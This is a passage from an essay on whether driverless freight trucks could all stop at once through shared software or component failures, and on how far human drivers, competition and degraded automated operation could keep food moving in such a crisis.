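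Competition should help, because companies with separate software are unlikely to fail together by chance. Suppose four companies each have one week-long stoppage every ten years on average. If the stoppages are independent, all four will stop in the same week less than once in a billion years. However, if all four depend on the same component and it fails once a century, they will all stop once a century, and adding a fifth company that depends on it will make no difference. The component might be a chip, a mobile network, satellite positioning or a general AI model from which several companies have built their driving software. CrowdStrike's faulty file hit organisations that had little in common except a supplier. A government might also ground every company's trucks after one company's truck had a serious accident, if it suspected that the others shared the fault.

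If four companies each carried a quarter of the freight, even separate failures would be a problem. One of the four would stop every two and a half years on average, and the lost quarter would be more than the 20% that the remaining trucks could replace in the earlier example. Driverless trucks might also have less spare capacity, because they may already run day and night. A truck with a human driver stands idle while the driver sleeps, so it can do more work with a second driver. Competition therefore makes a total stoppage much less likely, but large partial stoppages could still happen.

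The last reply is that people can drive the vehicles again. On 2 November 2000, seven weeks after that year's protest blockades ended, the Home Secretary told Parliament that the army had trained up to 1,000 regular soldiers who might be able to drive tankers in an emergency (Hansard, 2000). That would be far too long to wait for food, but the soldiers were ready before the next protest, and 1,000 drivers is close to the number of tankers needed to keep all of Britain's cars running. Because a country needs so few loads to survive, even a modest reserve of drivers would be very valuable.

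Driving skill would fade if people rarely used it. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues used a simulator to test whether 16 airline pilots had kept their manual flying skills. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next without the automation. This result is fairly encouraging for the first years after trucks become driverless, when former drivers could return after a short refresher. We can infer little from it about a stoppage 30 years later, when most adults might never have driven anything. Training them on heavy trucks during a crisis would take weeks and cause many crashes.

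In some emergencies, automated trucks could keep running without human drivers. If a fault made trucks misjudge closed lanes, a government could let them move food at walking pace behind an escort car and accept a higher risk of accidents. This would not work if an attacker had erased the software or destroyed the computers that controlled the brakes. Human drivers might not be able to help then either, because some companies have designed trucks without a cab to save weight and money. A government that wants people to be able to take over would have to require manual controls and keep some drivers in practice while companies are still building trucks with cabs.
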